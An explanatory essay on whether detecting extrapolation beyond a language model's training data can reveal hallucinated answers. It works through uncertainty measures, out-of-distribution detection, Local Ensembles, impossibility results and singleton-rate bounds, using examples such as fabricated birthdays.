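# Can detecting extrapolation beyond known data reveal fabricated language model answers?

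## What is a fabricated answer, and what could a warning signal measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods in the same fluent prose. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. One proposed remedy is an alarm that monitors the model as it answers, detects when a question goes beyond what the training data support, and flags or withholds the answer.

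*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case for a warning signal to catch. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's lead author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three chatbots gave three different titles and years, all wrong. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it, because it looked just like a correct one.

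### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put a typical token at three or four characters. The program turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them in the light of the surrounding text. The vectors inside the layers are the model's activations. From the last layer's vector at the end of the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

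pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example in which a model fills a gap in a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. The model assigns "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. (Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these probabilities.) The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token until it draws one that marks the end. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is by dividing the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "raise" would be drawn about 99.9% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the same question can get a different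 answer on each attempt, which is presumably why the model gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it (−0.51 for "raise" and −2.30 for "hold"). The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Long answers score lower on this sum merely because they are long, so researchers usually take the average per token instead. Farquhar and colleagues find some empirical success but little theoretical justification for this averaging. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability), so a higher perplexity means that the model gave the text a lower probability per token.

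Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as "03-07", written as three tokens with probabilities of 0.2 for "03", 0.99 for the hyphen and 0.1 for "07". The average log-probability is −1.31 and the perplexity is 3.7, which is equivalent to choosing among about 3.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Leaving out the hyphen, which is only formatting, raises the perplexity to 7.1. Any average over a whole answer has this problem, because formatting and filler dilute the few tokens that state the fact.

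The model does not look anything up in this loop. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, it learns to predict a huge body of text that has no labels for true and false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that has to continue the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The sentence calls for a date, and the model has learned what dates look like, whether or not this one appeared in its data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares such facts to the birthdays of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs by training on millions of photographs, but it cannot learn when an animal was born from any number of them. Developers use later stages of training to reduce the guessing, with partial success.

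### What an observer can read while the model runs

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read all of these quantities as the model generates an answer. This includes the developer's staff and outside researchers who work with open-weight models, whose learned parameters are published. Customers of closed models see far less, and some see less than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that log-probabilities had worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but were missing from newer models. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, and that this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK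 相容性*, a Chinese-language page about using Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the log-probability field as ignored in that interface.

An outsider can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers, using only their text. Another workaround, mentioned by Pesaranghader and Li, is to run the closed model's answer through a separate open model and read the probabilities the open model assigns. They warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty about a text it did not write, and that the two models' knowledge may differ.

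### Hallucination, fabrication and confident error

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Published definitions differ in detail. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define it as confident incorrectness, where "confident" means only that the answer expresses no doubt. On their definition, a wrong guess that begins "I am not sure, but maybe" is not a hallucination. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

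A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model makes up an answer it has no knowledge of, such as a birth date or citation. Many hallucinations are not fabrications. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and the prompt contained everything needed to find it, so the model failed at counting rather than lacking knowledge. Alansari and Luqman draw a related distinction between factual contradiction, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and factual fabrication, such as reporting that one Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. Their test is whether anything in the real world could verify the claim, which is slightly different from whether the model had the knowledge. For example, the three dates given for Kalai's birthday were fabrications, even though a register of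 births could verify the correct date.

"Confident error" is ambiguous because an answer can be confident in two senses. It may be worded without hedges such as "perhaps", or it may score as certain on some measure, such as a high log-probability or perfect agreement among repeated samples. The birthday answers were worded confidently, but no two samples agreed. This mismatch is the best reason to hope for a warning signal, because measurements may still reveal uncertainty that the wording doesn't express.

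### Two opposite meanings of "confabulation"

Many papers call fabricated answers "confabulations", but the term can mislead. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample tokens. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data.

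Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if it persists when they reword the question, change the instructions and vary the sampling settings, with the model never giving the right answer or expressing doubt. If any of these variations produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The wrong answer about Sotorasib, the standard example of a confabulation in 2024, is a semantic illusion under this 2026 definition, because the model answers correctly on other attempts. Yarin Gal is an author of both this paper and the 2024 one. The older sense remains in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, describes confabulations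 as answers that contradict each other across repeated samples, and gives "fabrication" as another name for them.

The terms "persistent error" and "recoverable error" avoid the clash between the two definitions of confabulation. A persistent error is a false answer that no rewording of the question corrects, and a recoverable error is one that some rewording does correct. The birthday error could fit both definitions of confabulation, since a model may give a different wrong date every time and never the right one. A model that picked dates uniformly at random would have about a 3% chance of giving the right one at least once in ten rewordings, and its guesswork would then be mistaken for recoverable knowledge. Kim and colleagues say that their labels depend on how many variations they try, and that further trials can only move an error from persistent to recoverable.

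### Missing knowledge and open questions

Uncertainty is epistemic when the model lacks knowledge that more data could supply. For example, a question about Kalai's birthday has one correct answer, which the model doesn't have but might have learned from a single training document. Uncertainty is aleatoric when a question has several acceptable answers, such as a request to name a European capital, or depends on a random outcome, such as the roll of a die. More data would not reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

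A model's answers can look equally uncertain when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name a capital city, and when the model doesn't know the one right answer, such as a person's birthday. In both cases the model spreads its probability over many tokens, each answer gets a low log-probability, and repeated samples disagree, even though every capital it names is right and nearly every birthday is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty, and they would welcome methods that did. Their method corrects for differences in wording. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and then measures the spread across meanings, which they call semantic entropy.

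Benchmarks of trivia questions hide much of this difficulty, because their authors choose questions with one agreed answer. Ordinary users do not.

### Unfamiliarity, uncertainty and falsehood

A detector might score how unfamiliar the question is, how uncertain the model is about its answer, or how likely the answer is to be false. Users care about whether the answer is false. A model extrapolates when it answers a question that its training data do not settle. The proposal to catch fabrications by detecting extrapolation uses unfamiliarity and uncertainty as signs that an answer is false. It assumes that an unfamiliar question makes the model uncertain and that an uncertain model tends to be wrong.

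Kalai's birthday fits that assumption fully, but other questions don't. Hardly any document can contain the sum 48,213 + 7,604, so the question is literally new, but a capable model will add the numbers correctly and with near certainty. The request for a European capital is very familiar and leaves the model uncertain, yet its answer is true. Popular misconceptions are the worst case for a warning signal. The training text is full of them, so the question is familiar, the model assigns its false answer a high probability, and every sample agrees. Pesaranghader and Li write that entropy measures "fail completely" on such errors because the probabilities peak sharply on the wrong answer.

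An unfamiliarity score based only on the question also can't distinguish true answers from false ones, because it is the same whatever the model writes. For example, it assigns the same risk to the G12C and G12D answers about sotorasib, though only one is true. At best, it can identify questions on which errors are common.

Whether an answer is false depends on facts outside the model, so a system needs outside information to score falsehood directly. It could check the answer against a database. Its builders could also use answers that people have marked true or false to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as likely error from the model's activations. They would then need experiments to test whether the probe works on new sets of questions.

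### How researchers grade a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer scoring 0.9 outranks all three true answers, and the one scoring 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

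AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not mean that a risk score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. AUROC also does not depend on how common false answers are, which can make it misleading when they are rare. If the system raises a warning for scores above 0.5, it flags one false answer and one true one, so half its warnings are correct. If each true answer were replaced with a hundred copies, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the system would flag a hundred true answers for every false one.

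A detector's measured performance also depends on which answers count as errors. Farquhar and colleagues score their method against all incorrect answers, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy is not suited to find, so their figures understate how well it finds arbitrary ones. Kim and colleagues point out that scores can also be too high. If graders mark "I don't know" as incorrect, a detector gets credit for flagging a response that already warns the reader.

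## What does it mean for a language model to go beyond its known data?

Detecting extrapolation requires a numerical measure of whether the training data settle a question. Researchers have proposed several measures, which often give conflicting results for the same input. The oldest depends on where the input lies relative to the training data, another on how probable the input is, and a more recent one on whether models that fit the data equally well would give different answers.

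### Outside the region that the data occupy

Picture each training example as a nail in a board, placed according to two measurements, and stretch a rubber band around all the nails. The area inside the band is the convex hull of the data. In any number of dimensions, a point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. On the textbook definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. With two measurements this works well. If a model has learned to predict weight from the ages and heights of children between 5 and 10, the hull test flags a question about a 40-year-old.

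Text must be converted into numbers before we can test whether it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region containing every training point. A language model's activations can provide these numbers, but each activation vector may have thousands of dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, even when it comes from the same source as the training data.

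Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each with a single measurement. A new example from the same source falls outside their range about 2% of the time. If each example instead has 100 independent measurements, a new one falls within the range on all of them only about 14% of the time. It falls within the hull even less often, because the combination of measurements can be unusual (very tall and very light, say) even when each one is within its range.

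Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It applies when the N training points and the new point are drawn independently and uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The theorem describes a limit, so the threshold is only a guide for any particular d. It is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and about 2 × 10⁷⁴ at 512.

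The researchers also tested photographs, because real data do not fill a ball evenly. They ran a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet through a trained image network, which represents each image as 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

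The hull can need exponentially many points even when data have few underlying degrees of freedom, as natural data might. Balestriero and colleagues found this with artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

Modern networks perform well on test images, even though nearly all of those images fall outside the convex hull of the training data and so count as extrapolation in this sense. A detector that used the same test on a chatbot would likewise flag almost every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. If it gave every answer the same score, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The underlying problem was known before large language models. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), a paper on plotting the predictions of statistical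 models, warns that data become sparser as the number of input variables rises, so many predictions become extrapolations.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) applies the same geometry to whole sources of data instead of single points. A new source is inside the hull if it is a mixture of the training sources. This version avoids the problem of high dimensionality, but it classifies a stream of questions, while a user wants to know about one answer. Detectors that measure distance from familiar text, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, give each question its own graded score.

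### Improbable under the training distribution

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. Probability seems like the natural measure because training raises the probability of text in the corpus, so text the model gives a low probability should be unfamiliar.

However, a sentence's familiar form is not evidence that it is true. "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on 3 July" has 366 versions, one for each possible date, and only one is true. A model whose training data lacked his birthday will give them all roughly similar probabilities, which differ slightly depending on how often each date appears in other contexts. Any probability threshold that rejects the false versions will therefore also reject the true one.

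Likelihood has also failed at the easier task of recognising data of a different kind from the training data. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*, a blog post that accompanies a paper on novelty detection, describes the best-known case. Two research groups trained generative image models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Measured as −log₂ of the likelihood, where a lower figure means a more likely image, the CIFAR-10 images scored about 10,000 and the house numbers about 7,000. The models had therefore assigned the house numbers a likelihood about 2³⁰⁰⁰ times higher than that of images like those they were trained on.

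The post explains this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If someone flips it 10,000 times, they will almost certainly get between 5,800 and 6,200 heads, yet the single most likely sequence is all heads, which nobody will ever see. On the same scale as the images, where lower means more likely, all heads scores about 7,370 and a typical sequence about 9,710. Smooth, simple images are like the all-heads sequence for image models, which give the highest likelihood to an image of one constant colour.

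A typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high, also failed. When the researchers showed the CIFAR-10 models a set of celebrity portraits, almost all of them fell within the normal likelihood range. The coin example again shows how this can happen. A sequence of 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails has exactly the same probability as a well-mixed sequence with the same totals, even though its order is plainly odd.

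Part of this problem applies only to images, because their likelihoods are densities, which change when the same picture is stored in a different colour system. The part shown by the coin sequences also applies to text, because both are discrete. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time came close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that detectors trained on artificial outliers still failed on certain unfamiliar datasets.

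The blog post instead proposes measuring an input's novelty by how strongly it would change the model's parameters if the model trained on it. On this view, an input is novel if it contains structure that the model has not learned but could learn. A driver can learn something from seeing a skateboarder for the first time, but not from passing a cloud of a shape never seen before, even though that shape is extremely improbable. The calculation uses the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each parameter changes. The definition closest to the ordinary meaning of extrapolation is also based on gradients.

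### Models that fit the data equally well but disagree

Suppose a shop has sold one apple and one pear for £2, and two apples and two pears for £4. A model with two parameters, the price of an apple and the price of a pear, fits these bills perfectly as long as the two prices add up to £2. Every such model predicts £6 for three apples and three pears, even though this basket lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. But for three apples and one pear, the prediction is £3 if apples cost 50p, £4 if they cost £1, and £5 if they cost £1.50. The data do not determine the answer, so a trained model's prediction depends on where its training happened to stop.

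In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) call such a prediction underdetermined, meaning that many different predictions fit the training data and the model's design equally well. The design matters as much as the data, so even the £6 is no longer determined if the shop might give discounts.

The direct test for extrapolation is to train many models from different random seeds and see where they disagree, but this takes far too much compute for a large language model. Madras and colleagues' method, Local Ensembles, instead looks for alternatives near the one model they have. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) helps explain why this might work. Training adjusts the parameters until they reach a flat basin, a region where the loss, the measure of error on the training data, is low. Different runs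 stop at different points in the basin, which all fit the training data but can give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

1. Measure how sharply the training loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are the directions and its eigenvalues are the curvatures. In the fruit example, with squared error as the loss, raising both prices together has a curvature of 20. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a curvature of 0.
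2. Find the m steepest directions and treat everything at right angles to them as flat. An algorithm called the Lanczos iteration can do this without ever writing out the full Hessian.
3. For a new input x, compute the gradient g(x) of the prediction. For a basket of fruit this is simply the number of apples and pears: (3, 3) or (3, 1).
4. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the steep directions, and take the length of what is left as the extrapolation score:

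E(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ) g(x)‖

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the m steepest directions. The basket (3, 3) scores 0. For (3, 1) the steep part is (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1), so the score is √2, or about 1.41.

Madras and colleagues prove that this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions when the parameters move at random within the flat directions. The proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the parameters, which holds only for small moves. The argument that such moves preserve the fit also assumes that training has continued until the loss stopped changing, and that m separates steep directions from flat ones. If m is too low, the score includes directions that the data constrain and comes out too high. If m is too high, the score leaves out some directions that the data don't constrain.

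To test whether the score tracks disagreement between networks, they trained twenty small networks on each of four standard datasets. The correlation between the score and the spread of the networks' predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the ages of shellfish, and 0.50 for diabetes. They also trained networks on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The gap lies inside the convex hull, so the hull test would classify it as interpolation. The networks disagreed less in the gap than beyond the ends of the data, which made this extrapolation harder to detect.

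Local Ensembles did worse on a test with faces. The researchers trained a network to label photographs as male or not, using only pictures in which every man wore glasses and nobody else did. The network got 3% wrong on new pictures of that kind and 98% wrong on pictures that broke the pattern. One version of Local Ensembles separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the 0.74 from using the network's top probability. The other version got 0.36, worse than guessing. When the task was to predict whether annotators had marked a face "attractive", both versions scored between 0.45 and 0.58. These scores are poor, given that the networks were almost always wrong on the pictures that broke the pattern. A likely reason is that every nearby setting of the parameters relies on the same shortcut, while a network that had learned to look at faces would have very different parameters.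 Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot replace ensembles that cover several separate solutions.

The other obstacle is the memory that large models would need. The face experiment used 3,000 directions, each a list of numbers as long as the list of parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, storing 3,000 directions at two bytes per number would take 42 terabytes. Seven years later, *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) still identifies memory as the limit on using a related family of methods with large models.

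Another difficulty is specific to models that output probabilities, which can agree with one another and still fabricate answers. Suppose twenty language models, trained from different seeds, all give each day of the year about a 1 in 365 chance of being Kalai's birthday. A score based on disagreement between their probabilities would be low, yet any date they produced would be a fabrication. The uncertainty about the birthday may appear only in the variation among a single model's answers, which is separate from the variation between models.

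### Error bars from uncertain weights

The most recent attempt to scale this idea up appeared in October 2026. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start from one trained network and treat its weights (the parameters on its connections) as uncertain. They find a handful of directions in which the training loss curves most, shift the weights at random along them, and run the network after each shift. The spread of the outputs becomes an error bar. Along direction j, the variance of the random shift is

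σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the curvature, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β sets how much the data count. In standard Bayesian statistics β grows with the number of training examples, so the shifts along steep directions shrink towards nothing. Edeling and Coveney use a β that does not grow. They add directions until 90% error bars contain at least 90% of a set of held-out examples.

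On a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, Edeling and Coveney's version needed three directions, while the standard version covered only about 60% of the examples with fifty. The nearest thing to a chatbot in their experiments is a network of 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings from the unaltered network, 8,692 were valid molecules. Shifting the weights along three directions with their version reduced that to 4,435, while the standard version left it almost unchanged. They describe this as a study of sensitivity, meaning how much the shifts alter the output. It does not test whether high uncertainty identifies the invalid strings. Highfield (2026), who has co-authored other work with Coveney, also notes in the sympathetic account *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown the method detecting hallucinations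 in a chatbot.

A more basic worry for detecting extrapolation is that the method keeps the steep directions that Local Ensembles discards. Edeling and Coveney have a sound reason for this: large shifts along flat directions can move a network outside the region where their approximation holds, which distorts the error bars. But in the fruit example, using only the steep direction makes the error bar for three apples and three pears 1.5 times as wide as the one for three apples and one pear, even though the data determine the price of the first basket and not the second. Checking against held-out bills would not expose the mistake if those bills, like the training bills, all had equal numbers of apples and pears. Good error bars on familiar inputs are useful to an engineer, but they don't establish that the method will detect unfamiliar inputs.

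### Support and truth

The table sorts four claims by whether the training data support them and whether they are true. A claim is supported if the training text states or clearly favours it.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Paris is the capital of France. | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is true (for a model trained before October 2026). |
| Unsupported | The local smoothing conjecture is a theorem in every dimension (for the model that proved it). | Adam Tauman Kalai was born on 3 July. |

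The two mathematical examples come from OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, an announcement of 26 October 2026. The 1991 local smoothing conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's model found a proof for all dimensions on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. No training document can have contained the proof, so an alarm that compared the output with known text would have flagged a correct and important result.

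The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve a basic problem in logic. Computer scientists widely accepted it, and hundreds of papers derived results from it. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models then proved it false. A model trained on the earlier literature would have had ample support for calling the hypothesis true, and the question would have looked familiar.

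Whether an answer goes beyond the training text depends on how much reasoning one allows. In one sense, the text does settle the local smoothing conjecture, since it contains the axioms from which the proof follows. But if every logical consequence of the text counts as supported, a detector may have to find a proof before it can determine whether the model went beyond the data.

The usefulness of an ideal alarm depends on how answers are distributed among the four cells. In an invented example of 1,000 answers, 70 are unsupported and false, 30 are supported and false, 140 are unsupported and true, and 760 are supported and true. An alarm that detected lack of support perfectly would catch 70% of the false answers, but only a third of the answers it flagged would be false. Its AUROC would be 0.77, and better detection of extrapolation could not raise any of these figures because the alarm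 already makes no mistakes about support.

### What no detector can do

No out-of-distribution (OOD) test can detect every distribution that differs from the original. If a test flags 5% of ordinary inputs as foreign, the 95% that it passes form a different distribution from the original, yet the test flags none of them. Anyone who knows how a test works can construct a distribution that it misses in this way.

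*Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* illustrates this point with photographs, drawing on a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang and colleagues. A stream of pictures from only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, for example cats, has a different distribution from the full dataset, but the difference can't be detected from a single cat picture.

The result assumes that the test judges one input at a time, that the designer must choose the test in advance, and that the foreign distribution can be anything. Detection can work much better without the last assumption. If the designer knows which foreign distribution to expect, the best test compares the input's probability under that distribution with its probability under the original one. Detection is then close to ordinary classification, and the designer must specify beforehand what the test should detect.

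Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on detecting whether a language model's outputs are true. They represent each possible world as the set of statements true in it, and assume that the real world is on a possibly infinite list of candidates. A detector receives statements that are true in the real world, one at a time. An adversary chooses the order, but every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether any given statement belongs to a candidate world or to the model's possible outputs. After each step, it gives a verdict on whether all the model's possible outputs are true. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict is correct and never changes again.

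Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can succeed exactly when the same true statements are enough to work out which candidate is the real world. Earlier work in learning theory had established that working this out is impossible for most collections of candidates. Suppose a club numbers its members from 1 and may have any finite number of them or infinitely many. A language model claims that every number has a member. The detector learns that member 1 exists, then member 2, and so on. If the club is infinite, the detector must at some point declare the model truthful. Say it does so after member 50. But the club may have exactly 50 members, in which case all further examples will be repeats, and the detector must eventually reverse its verdict. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals member 51 and repeats the process, so the detector never settles on a verdict.

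Some collections do allow detection. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the right one. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example of an impossible case, which appears to be a slip. It does not affect their theorem.)

A detector can succeed for any list of candidates if it eventually receives every possible statement, each correctly marked true or false. It only has to check whether the model's outputs include a statement marked false. In the club example, if the model outputs "member 51 exists", the detector can identify the error once it receives that statement marked false.

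Neither theorem involves prompts, limits computation, or specifies how long success takes. The verdict applies to the model as a whole, so one false output in a billion is enough to classify it as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues argue that assuming clean data and unlimited computing power makes their negative result stronger, since real detectors have neither. They are right, but they also require a verdict that is eventually perfect in every candidate world. Their theorem does not rule out a detector that ranks single answers correctly nine times out of ten, which would still be valuable.

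These results bear on the choice of training material. A detector trained only on familiar text gets no marked errors, so it resembles the detector in the negative result. The positive result supports training on labelled mistakes, but it assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels are enough and what happens when some are wrong. A real detector will have a limited supply of labelled errors, and only experiments can show whether what it learns from them extends to unlabelled ones.

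## Are answers about rare or unseen facts more often false?

The most literal way to detect extrapolation is to search the training text for the fact an answer states. If the fact is missing or rare, the answer is suspect. Researchers have mostly tested this on models with public training data.

### Accuracy on rarely mentioned facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

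These counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention just one of the two names, such as Dante or Florence, worked worse. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, that count no longer tracked accuracy. This is a problem for a warning system, which doesn't have the right answer and can only search for the names in the question and the model's answer.

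Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so rare questions were not simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which is good evidence that training on such documents makes answers more accurate.

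*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models get rare facts wrong for some reason other than failing to store them. Failed storage was a natural explanation in 2022, when Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions competitively. The 2026 study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The study counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, which in this example means two asking for the club and two for the band.

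The study measured a fact's obscurity by page views. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised these figures by 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points, respectively.

Recent models still make more errors on rare facts, but often the model has stored the fact and fails to retrieve it. Searching the corpus would not catch such an error, because the fact is there. A different prompt would probably correct many of these errors. Counting how often two names appear together also can't show which way of asking will fail, because the count is the same in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the order of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse.

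Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. It doesn't include most people's birthdays, and there is a mathematical argument that models will make errors on facts that appear once or never.

### Estimating the unseen from what appears once

Suppose a training set contains ten birthday notices: five for Albert Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two obscure people. How likely is the next notice to concern someone new? One way to estimate this is to remove each notice in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They fail to do so in two cases out of ten, so the estimate is 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It equals the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. (The total here is ten notices, not four people.)

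Kalai and colleagues use this fraction, which they call the singleton rate, to set a lower limit on the errors of a base model, meaning a model that has only been through pretraining. Imagine a training set of 100 million birthday questions with answers, of which 20 million concern people who appear only once. If new questions come from the same source, about 20% of them will concern people who never appeared at all. No pattern in the data reveals their birthdays, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. For birthdays, the theorem is

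error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. In this example it gives an error rate of at least 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 0.90 and the bound would say nothing.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, a calibrated forecaster's 30% chance of rain is followed by rain 30% of the time. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ. For all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and under the data. A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" about people absent from its training data, but it would then be miscalibrated, because the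 source of that data does give answers about such people. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

The singletons only show how many people are missing from the data, and the theorem does not claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong. A model could remember all 20 million of them and still be wrong about the people it never encountered. For such a model, searching the corpus for the person would detect errors almost perfectly, because every error would concern someone absent from the corpus and almost every answer about such a person would be wrong.

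That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training set. Birthdays come close to meeting the conditions on answers, but few other facts do. For example, a person's surname gives some clue to their nationality.

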